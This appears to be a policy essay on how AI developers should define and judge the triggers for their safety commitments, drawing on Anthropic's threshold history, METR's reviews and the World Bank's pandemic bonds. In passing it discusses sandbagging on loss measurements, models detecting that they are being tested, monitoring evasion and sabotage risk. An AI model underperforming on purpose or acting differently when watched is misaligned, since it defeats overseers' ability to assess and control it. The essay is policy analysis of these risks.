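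The trigger's threshold will be hard to choose. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. It also notes that scores from different labs aren't directly comparable, because labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

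The more serious objection is that loss does not register reinforcement learning at all. In this stage, which follows pretraining, the model practises tasks such as writing code and adjusts according to how well it did. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he welcomed Pachocki's idea. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

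OpenAI's own chart supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception, even though OpenAI's models learned to reason at length in that time. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so the measure may track progress better over the next few years than it did over the last few.

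Kaplan also argues that a lab could easily worsen its loss by changing how it trains, without making the model weaker. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of models drifting from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, according to Anthropic's reply, labs held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

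The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is enough to rule out loss as the only trigger. That conclusion doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, though Anthropic isn't a neutral critic, since it competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any shared limit. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. A workable limit might apply as soon as *any* of these measures reached its threshold. An outside tester could keep the text for the loss measurement secret and solve the token problem by scoring loss per character. But a tester who saw only the final score probably couldn't detect deliberate underperformance.

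### Forecasts

Forecasts let developers act before the event, which no measurement of the present can do. OpenAI's example of a better-than-even chance within two years is a forecast trigger, but it doesn't say who makes the forecast. Naming one forecaster isn't enough, because several forecasters will disagree and somebody has to combine their answers.

The method used to combine forecasts can decide whether a trigger is met. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI within two years at 30%, 40% and 99%, and the trigger is set at 50%. The median, 40%, doesn't meet it, but the mean, 56%, does. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 75% here because the one very confident expert dominates. The drafter should choose the method before seeing any forecasts. For a small panel that includes interested parties, the median is the safest choice because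 one person can't move it far.

Anyone who uses a public forecasting platform's probability to avoid choosing a panel also adopts the platform's definition of the event. Metaculus, which pools predictions from thousands of users, has two well-known questions on general AI. The "weakly general" version requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, reach 90% on a set of language puzzles, score well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and explore the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioning, get high marks on MMLU and on programming problems, and assemble a scale model of a 1979 Ferrari from its instructions.

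These questions try to be precise, but one relies on the Loebner Prize, which stopped running around 2020. The harder question includes the Ferrari requirement. If robotics lags, a promise tied to that question could go untriggered for years, even if software were already doing most office work. Neither question mentions economically valuable work, the basis of the Charter's definition.

A trigger based on a forecast can also go unmet because forecasters believe the promise. If a promise to slow down takes effect at a 50% forecast of AGI, and forecasters expect developers to keep it, they will lower their forecasts, perhaps to below 50%. A drafter can avoid this by asking forecasters for the chance of AGI if nobody acts on the promise. Averaging the forecast over a month or more also helps, since an interested party could move a public forecast for a day.

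### Triggers that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic has the most developed example of a promise that depends on competitors. Appendix A of its current policy sets out three scenarios, each with its own commitment, and two of those commitments can require delay.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has "strong evidence" that *all* competitors at or near that level can make such arguments, and it must then match their overall safety. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" but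 not a delay.

The two delay promises leave a large gap between them. If a competitor with weak safeguards is a few months behind Anthropic, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. This is close to the race that people worry about most. Anthropic left the gap on purpose, in line with its argument against pausing alone, but it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

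Uncertainty, like the gap, leaves Anthropic free to carry on, because unclear evidence is neither "clear" nor "strong". Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". It intended "highly capable" to match its automated-research threshold, which it says it has met, so the rest of the trigger depends mostly on facts about other companies, which those companies keep secret.

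Suppose every developer made promises like these. In the simplest case, Halden promises to pause if its rival Brandt pauses, and Brandt promises to pause if Halden does.

| What happens | Halden's promise | Brandt's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Kept | Kept |
| Neither pauses | Kept | Kept |
| Only Halden pauses | Kept | Broken |
| Only Brandt pauses | Broken | Kept |

Both companies keep their promises if both pause or if neither does. The wording doesn't require either to pause first, so each can wait for evidence that the other has paused, which can't exist until one of them does.

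How confident Halden must be that Brandt will pause before pausing itself depends on the payoffs. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to each company, both racing is worth 2, pausing alone is worth 0, and racing while the other pauses is worth 3. If Halden thinks Brandt will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. With these payoffs, the companies will keep racing if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to pause, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

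A common certifier, a single body that both companies trust and give access to, could raise that number. Each company signs a promise to pause on the same stated date if the certifier announces that both have signed and that it has the access needed to check them. Neither company is bound until that announcement. Because the trigger is a public event, neither has to guess about its rival or go first. The certifier can also compare the companies' secret data without showing either company the other's.

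A certifier isn't enough if the best outcome for a company is to race while the other pauses. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, Halden does better by racing whatever Brandt does, even if it is certain that Brandt will pause. A certifier could then only expose the cheating, so the agreement would also need a penalty. One of the main disagreements behind the debate over pacing is which set of payoffs describes the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that they want shared limits, which fits the first set, but a company planning to race alone would have reason to say the same.

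Some of the arrangements needed to check a trigger may be on the way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and monitor figures such as the share of AI research done by AI. A common certifier would also need similar access to Anthropic's rivals, and authority to make the announcement.

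### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are a well-known warning against too much precision. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of these bonds to help poor countries respond to epidemics. Investors received high interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a set of numerical conditions. The bonds and related insurance contracts together covered up to $425 million.

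For a coronavirus, the full payout required at least 2,500 deaths in developing countries, with more than 20 in a second country. Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and case numbers had to be growing according to a statistical formula in the bond documents. AIR Worldwide, a modelling firm, did the calculation using data from the World Health Organization (WHO).

In 2020 the conditions were met one at a time. The WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. China's reported deaths passed 2,500 in late February, and Iran's passed 20 a few days later. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, but the twelve weeks, counted from December 31, did not end until March 24. On April 17, AIR Worldwide reported that the last condition, growth, had been met as of March 31. By then the WHO had counted well over 100,000 deaths. The payout was $195.84 million, split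 among 64 of the poorest countries, an average of about $3 million each.

The scheme was supposed to supply money early, when it could do most to contain an outbreak, but it paid 78 days after an emergency was declared. The bonds had already failed to pay out for an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were "designed to fail".

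The trigger had to be precise because investors were unlikely to buy bonds that paid out whenever an official judged an epidemic serious. Precision also meant that nobody could dispute what investors owed once the conditions were met. The drafters chose the source, the threshold and the adjudicator well, but they chose the wrong thing to observe. A confirmed death toll after twelve weeks is good evidence that a pandemic has happened but poor evidence that one is starting. An AI developer's commitment would have the same flaw if it took effect only after a confirmed catastrophe, or after several independent studies of one.

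### A precise trigger with a broader backstop

Alongside the bonds, the World Bank ran a smaller cash fund that officials could release using expert judgment. They spent about $61 million of it on the Ebola epidemic for which the bonds did not pay out. A drafter can build the same combination into a single promise by joining a rule to a standard with "or".

Halden's condition would keep its threshold of two break-ins in twenty attempts and add "or if the adjudicator finds, in writing, that the model can break into well-defended company networks unaided". The threshold settles ordinary cases with little work. The broader wording covers a model that fails on the practice network because of some quirk and then breaks into three real ones.

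The backstop catches some dangerous models that the test misses, but it also adds some false alarms. Suppose the test alone misses 30 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly stops 5 of every 100 harmless ones. If the adjudicator catches half of the missed models and wrongly stops another 4 harmless ones, Halden misses 15 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly stops 9 of every 100 harmless ones. This is an improvement when a miss does much more damage than a false alarm.

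The backstop still makes the trigger less predictable. If the trigger were only a number, Halden's sales staff could look at a test result and promise customers a delivery date, but with the backstop a model can pass the test and still be held back. A critic can also ask for a finding before every launch. The uncertainty is worse for promises between rivals, because Brandt can no longer work out from published scores whether Halden is bound. Many loan agreements similarly combine numerical limits on a company's debt with a "material adverse change" clause, and banks are wary of relying on that clause alone because a court might disagree with them.

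A drafter can keep much of the certainty by limiting the backstop. The drafter can name who may ask for a finding, allow one request per model, and give the adjudicator thirty days to answer with reasons. The adjudicator should be able to use the broader wording to bring the promise into force when the number hasn't, but nobody should be able to use it to switch the promise off. If Halden wrote "unless Halden determines that the model poses no real danger", it would be back to deciding for itself whether the promise applied.

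## How much proof is enough, and what happens in doubt

Even a precise trigger will leave cases where nobody can tell whether the condition holds. A drafter can prepare for them by stating who has to prove what, to what standard, and by when.

### Who has to prove it

A promise can apply once somebody shows that a model meets the trigger, or it can apply unless the developer shows that the model does not. This choice of who has the burden of proof matters only when people read the evidence differently. Suppose Halden's promise applies whenever there is more than a 10% chance that its model can break into company networks. If every expert puts the chance at 30%, the promise applies whoever has the burden. But if reasonable estimates run from 5% to 40%, a critic who has the burden can establish only that the chance is at least 5%, so the promise does not apply. If Halden has the burden, the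 promise applies because Halden cannot rule out the 40% estimate.

The burden of proof also affects how much Halden wants to test. If critics must prove that the model can break in, Halden does best by testing very little. A model that succeeds one time in ten still has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If Halden must prove that the model can't break in, it needs many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than one time in ten, Halden needs 29 failures in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A single success raises the requirement to 46 attempts. Showing a rate below one in a hundred takes 299 straight failures, and no number of failures can show that the rate is zero. A drafter who puts the burden on the developer must therefore specify what success rate is low enough.

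Anthropic's current promises about rivals put the burden of proof on whoever wants a delay. In 2025, its rule on weapons put it on whoever wanted to proceed.

### The safeguards Anthropic switched on in May 2025

The weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It expected that it might do this for long periods with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

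Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold for the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3, although it had improved at some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. That model, Claude Opus 4, released in May, did clearly better on the key tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tried before. Anthropic was still testing and had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it launched the model with ASL-3 in place.

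The safeguards included AI classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model.

Even with the burden of proof on the developer, a new model did not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day as Opus 4, did not approach the threshold. The burden did matter if testing was slow. Anthropic called its activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 proactive, but its own policy would not have let it launch the model in May with ordinary safeguards until it had finished showing that they were enough. It kept the right to remove ASL-3 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

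Treating a model "as though" it has crossed a threshold can leave a loophole. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next level up, ASL-4, before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the original promise, since it only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. A drafter can prevent this argument by stating that provisional treatment has all the consequences of a finding.

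Anthropic responded to doubt in a similar way in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability was getting harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. When the promised action takes as little work as writing a report, doing it can be easier than arguing about whether it is due.

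### The probability at which to act

The earlier comparison of expected losses, with a false alarm costing 1 and a missed trigger 9, works for any costs. Let *p* be the probability that the condition holds, *c* the cost of a false alarm and *h* the cost of a missed trigger. Saying yes is better when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*).

Suppose a false alarm causes 10 units of harm, and a missed trigger causes 10 units to Halden and 90 to the public. Halden waits until *p*, the probability that the trigger has been met, passes 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, while the public would want it to act at 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

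Suppose *p* is 0.3. Halden expects to lose 7 by acting and 3 by not acting, so it carries on. The public expects to lose 7 if Halden acts and 27 if it doesn't, so it would want Halden to stop. They agree about the evidence, and neither is being dishonest. More testing will not make them agree on what to do unless it moves *p* below 0.1 or above 0.5.

A drafter can settle this disagreement by writing the probability into the promise, for example "if the adjudicator finds at least a one-in-ten chance that the model can do this". With a phrase like "clear evidence", the adjudicator has to pick the number, and a developer acting as its own adjudicator will tend to pick one that reflects its own losses. The estimate of *p* will be rough, and a developer could still report 12% as 8%, but reporting 30% as 8% would be much harder.

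Some proposals set the bar on the chance of a disaster rather than on *p*, the chance that the model has the dangerous ability. *Responsible Scaling* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that developers define thresholds by absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a model that has the ability adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. The 0.01-point limit then corresponds to a *p* of 1%, ten times stricter than the public's bar in the example. An absolute limit is closer to what people care about, but the adjudicator has to estimate both probabilities, and tests of the model reveal little about how likely anyone is to misuse it.

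### Early warnings and safety margins

If safeguards take months to build, a developer that starts when a model reaches the threshold will finish too late. It needs an *early-warning level*, a lower score at which it starts to prepare. The distance between this level and the threshold is the *safety margin*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can be used to estimate how early a warning must come. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If safeguards take six months to build, the warning must come 7 points before they are needed, or 14 points if the pace doubles. A doubling is plausible, since models without reasoning had been improving at only 6 points a year. A developer that had set a six-month margin at that older pace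 would have allowed 3 points, which at 14 points a year lasts about eleven weeks.

Other delays add to the time it takes to build the safeguards. The developer may not notice a model's progress until the next scheduled check, and then someone has to decide what the results mean. The score also has an error of roughly 3 points either way for recent leading models. The table adds these up for a developer that checks every six months and takes a month to decide.

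| What the margin has to cover | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of building | 7 | 14 |
| Up to six months until the next check | 7 | 14 |
| One month to decide | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Measurement error | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18.2 | 33.3 |

Monthly checks would reduce the totals to about 12 and 22 points. These are worst cases because they assume that progress comes just after a check, which will not always happen. But a developer that allows only for building time will usually get its warning late.

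Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and it promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one check could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If Anthropic missed a check, the model could grow sixteenfold and go well past that level.

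In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. The new version of the policy asked for informal forecasts instead of a fixed multiple.

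It was right to admit this, but a rough forecast is easier to adjust after the fact than a number is. A drafter who can't justify a sixfold margin can still state a margin in months, publish the assumed pace of progress, and promise to widen the margin if progress speeds up.

The early-warning level also needs its own promised action, or the developer can pass it and do nothing. That action can be less demanding than the one at the threshold. Halden might start building safeguards and test more often at the warning level, and stop selling only at the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed but did not require its Responsible Scaling Officer to respond to a model just below a threshold by limiting further training until ASL-3 was ready.

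### Checks, deadlines and defaults

Checks can be scheduled at fixed intervals, such as every six months, or after a set amount of growth in the model, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Growth-based checks come sooner when progress speeds up, but they can miss improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompting. Anthropic has therefore used both and tested at whichever point came first. The drafter should also say what happens if a check is late, since a delay of three months might do harm. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its deadline, which did no harm, and said that the extra time had improved the tests.

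A deadline for the decision is useful only if the developer can't postpone the date it runs from. In 2025 Anthropic said that testing and the decision should "ideally" take about a month from the point when a model became notably more capable. Its current policy sets a firmer limit for one kind of report. Anthropic must publish an analysis of certain risky internal models within 30 days, but the 30 days start when Anthropic itself determines that a model is risky enough to need one. A better starting point is an event that outsiders could later verify, such as the end of a training run or the date of a test result.

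Some evidence will arrive too late for any sensible deadline. Anthropic found that its laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A late study can still be useful if it finds danger, because a stronger successor is probably dangerous too, but a finding that the old model was safe is little evidence that the new one is. The adjudicator will therefore often have to decide without the best evidence, and the promise needs a default for cases where the adjudicator makes no decision.

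The formula for *p* can help the drafter choose the default. Before anyone has tested a new model, the best guess at *p* may be the share of similar models that have met the condition. If one in five did, and the threshold is 10%, the promise should apply by default. If only one in a thousand did, that default would stop many harmless launches, and the drafter might reasonably choose the opposite.

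If the default is "applies", the adjudicator can block a launch by doing nothing. An outside adjudicator might do this because it is short of staff or dislikes the company. Halden could allow one thirty-day extension and then let the model go on sale to a small group of vetted customers while the work continues. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar middle course for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The company could use faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending some questions to a weaker model. If those failed, it would withdraw the model. The policy set no end date for the temporary measures, and a drafter should add one.

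### Living with false alarms

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 10% with two checks and 46% with twelve.

A low bar has the same effect. When an adjudicator acts on a 10% probability, nine out of ten such alarms will be false even if every estimate is perfect. Acting is still worthwhile under the formula, but people at the company may not see it that way. After the fourth false alarm, engineers may stop taking the tests seriously and executives may start asking to change the policy.

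A developer can reduce the number of alarms without raising the threshold by testing in stages. Anthropic suggested in its first policy starting with a simple multiple-choice test and giving harder tests only to models that did well on it. The simple test has to be very sensitive, because a dangerous model that does poorly on it never reaches the harder ones. Publishing the expected number of false alarms in advance also helps. A company that has told its staff and investors to expect four a year will find it harder to treat the fourth as proof that the system is broken.

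### Whether a low bar costs too much

Critics of low bars argue that developers will abandon a promise that is too burdensome to keep. Suppose a 10% bar would catch 90 of every 100 dangerous models, but there is a 40% chance that the developer drops the promise before it matters. The bar then catches 54 on average. A 25% bar that would catch 75, with only a 10% chance of being dropped, catches about 68 on average, so the stricter promise catches fewer dangerous models.

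Anthropic's history gives this argument some support. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When it replaced that commitment in February 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards for levels above ASL-3 might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". A developer that can neither prove its model is below such a threshold nor build the safeguards has to stop. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it was binding.

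But most of that cost comes from the promised action, and the drafter can specify different actions for different probabilities. The next table applies the formula to four actions Halden could take, keeping the cost of a missed trigger at 90. The costs are invented.

| Halden's action | Cost of a false alarm | Act when *p* passes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for suspicious customers | 1 | 1% |
| Filter the model's answers | 10 | 10% |
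| Sell only to vetted customers | 30 | 25% |
| Stop selling | 90 | 50% |

The table assumes that every action would prevent the same harm, which makes the less burdensome actions look better than they are. Even so, it shows how Halden could respond to weak evidence without shutting down its business each time. ASL-3 belongs near the less burdensome end, because Anthropic expected its classifiers to need moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions, but only in a narrow range of use.

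A developer can also prepare in advance so that a pause does less harm to its business. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. A company that has already spent the money it would need for a pause is likely to demand more proof before agreeing to one.

The objection is strongest for a pause that rivals do not join. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone lets less careful developers set the pace, the public also loses from a false alarm, and *c* should be higher. That could justify a 50% bar for a lone pause, but not for adding filters. The developer should have to publish and defend its estimate of *c* before it knows which model the bar will stop.

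## When the developer judges its own trigger

For most of the promises discussed so far, the developer gathers the evidence, estimates the probabilities and decides whether the trigger has been met. There are decent reasons for this self-assessment.

The developer knows its own models best. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It saw scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and it interviewed staff, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). But by the end, METR hadn't tried the unreleased models, while Anthropic's employees had been working with them.

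The developer can also decide faster and without revealing secrets. Halden's managers can meet on the day the test results arrive, whereas Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a report. Evidence that a lab is improving quickly may show rivals how to do the same. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

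A company may also promise more if it decides for itself whether the trigger has been met, because lawyers who expect an outsider to decide will try to write the commitment as narrowly as they can.

But the developer has a stake in the answer, and because it knows more than outsiders do, it can more easily defend a convenient one. Even Anthropic writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

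An honest developer may be just as hard to correct as a dishonest one, because people with a stake in the outcome tend to misjudge evidence without noticing.

### Two experiments on self-serving judgement

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave 94 pairs of participants the same case file, based on a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each participant privately predicted what the judge had awarded and could win a small cash prize for accuracy. Each pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money.

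Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In those pairs, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% failed to settle. The other half learned their roles only after reading. Their predictions differed by about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Nobody gained by making a biased prediction, so most of the bias must have arisen while people read the evidence already knowing their side.

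A developer always knows which side it is on before it reads its test results. But a later experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff suggests a simple partial remedy. When they told participants about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A drafter could require the developer to write the best argument that the trigger applies before it decides that it doesn't.

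People can also avoid learning what they would rather not know. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) picked B, the fair option.

In another version, the choosers still saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free. Of 32 choosers, 14 didn't click. Among the 16 choosers for whom the stranger's payments were the same as before, only 6 (38%) chose B. Many people who would have been fair if shown the stranger's payments took the extra dollar when they could avoid looking.

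These were small experiments with a few dollars at stake. An AI company has far more money at risk, but it also has employees who argue with each other and a reputation to lose. The results therefore indicate the likely direction of a self-assessing developer's bias, but not its size. Dana, Weber and Kuang's result also supports fixing the tests and their dates in advance, because a developer that chooses when to test can also choose not to test.

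### Anthropic's automated-research threshold, from 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic has revised and applied its automated-research threshold repeatedly, which makes it the best-documented case of self-assessment so far. In March 2025 the company split an earlier threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

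Anthropic decided in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the level of autonomy that would require the next tier of safeguards. METR (2025) saw some of the internal evidence for that decision only later, while reviewing another Anthropic report. Anthropic published that report in October as practice for duties that had not yet begun. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible".

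On February 10, 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, though it had doubts about how subjective the question had become. METR (2026) reviewed the accompanying sabotage report in March and agreed that the risk was very low. But METR thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have been less sensitive than they seemed, because the model could sometimes tell it was being tested.

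Two weeks after the February finding, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold. Version 3.0 had a single threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than replacing a junior researcher, so Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model could replace one, a question it had just described as increasingly difficult. But it kept much of the work that went with the old threshold. It added a separate category for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not a model crossed a threshold.

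Anthropic's Risk Report for February showed how a developer assessing itself can reach a sound conclusion on weak evidence. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a catastrophic way, and relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey was small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of later information, including its own tests of the model.

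In April, version 3.1 added that a model would also meet the threshold if it could replace the company's researchers. Anthropic then had to assess a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on that assessment, records that the model beat the best humans on every automated-research task, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. But capability scores were rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, a range mostly above two, depending on how Anthropic measured the change.

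Anthropic still found that the model had not met the threshold, because it attributed the faster progress to human ideas after interviewing the people behind them. Researchers, however, are not impartial about how much of their success they owe to their tools. Anthropic also argued, reasonably, that a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, and so is weak evidence of what that model will contribute to the next one. It was less confident that this model fell short of the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

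On July 8, Anthropic revised the threshold again, in version 3.4. Progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, as well as twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. Ideas are getting harder to find, so without AI tools the pace would now be 5 points, but with them it is still 10. AI has doubled the pace, but progress would have to reach 20 points a year to meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. That reason is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet, one week before the July 15 cut-off for the next Risk Report.

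Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again found that the company's models had not met the threshold, but Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to an article carried by Webull, and the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

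### METR's reviews and the November determination

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less definite in the private version, which METR could also read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR criticised the public version for understating the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to measure, but "less than two" sounds comfortably below the threshold.

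| Estimate | How many times faster | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Less than 2 | Less confident than before |
| Anthropic, private August report | Just below 2 | Plausibly above 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 | Not given |
| METR, trend in capability scores to October | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 with different assumptions |
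| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. METR's October figures compare Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Progress was relatively slow for part of that earlier period, which may exaggerate the change. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest extended pace as one of its baselines.

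METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So the August answer was probably defensible, but its public wording made the case look clearer than it was.

By October the case for saying yes was stronger. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra gave her personal view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

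A strict reader could use METR's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic's wording requires a pace at least double what it would expect without significant help from AI, which here means 2.4, so a pace of 2 is not enough. Cotra's summary of the threshold includes only the comparison with past progress, which a pace of 2 may satisfy. Both answers are fair readings of the evidence, so the choice of adjudicator could easily have decided the result.

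Anthropic changed its assessment in stages in the documents for its share sale. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the threshold was met, a judgment based partly on future models.

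The last two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions.

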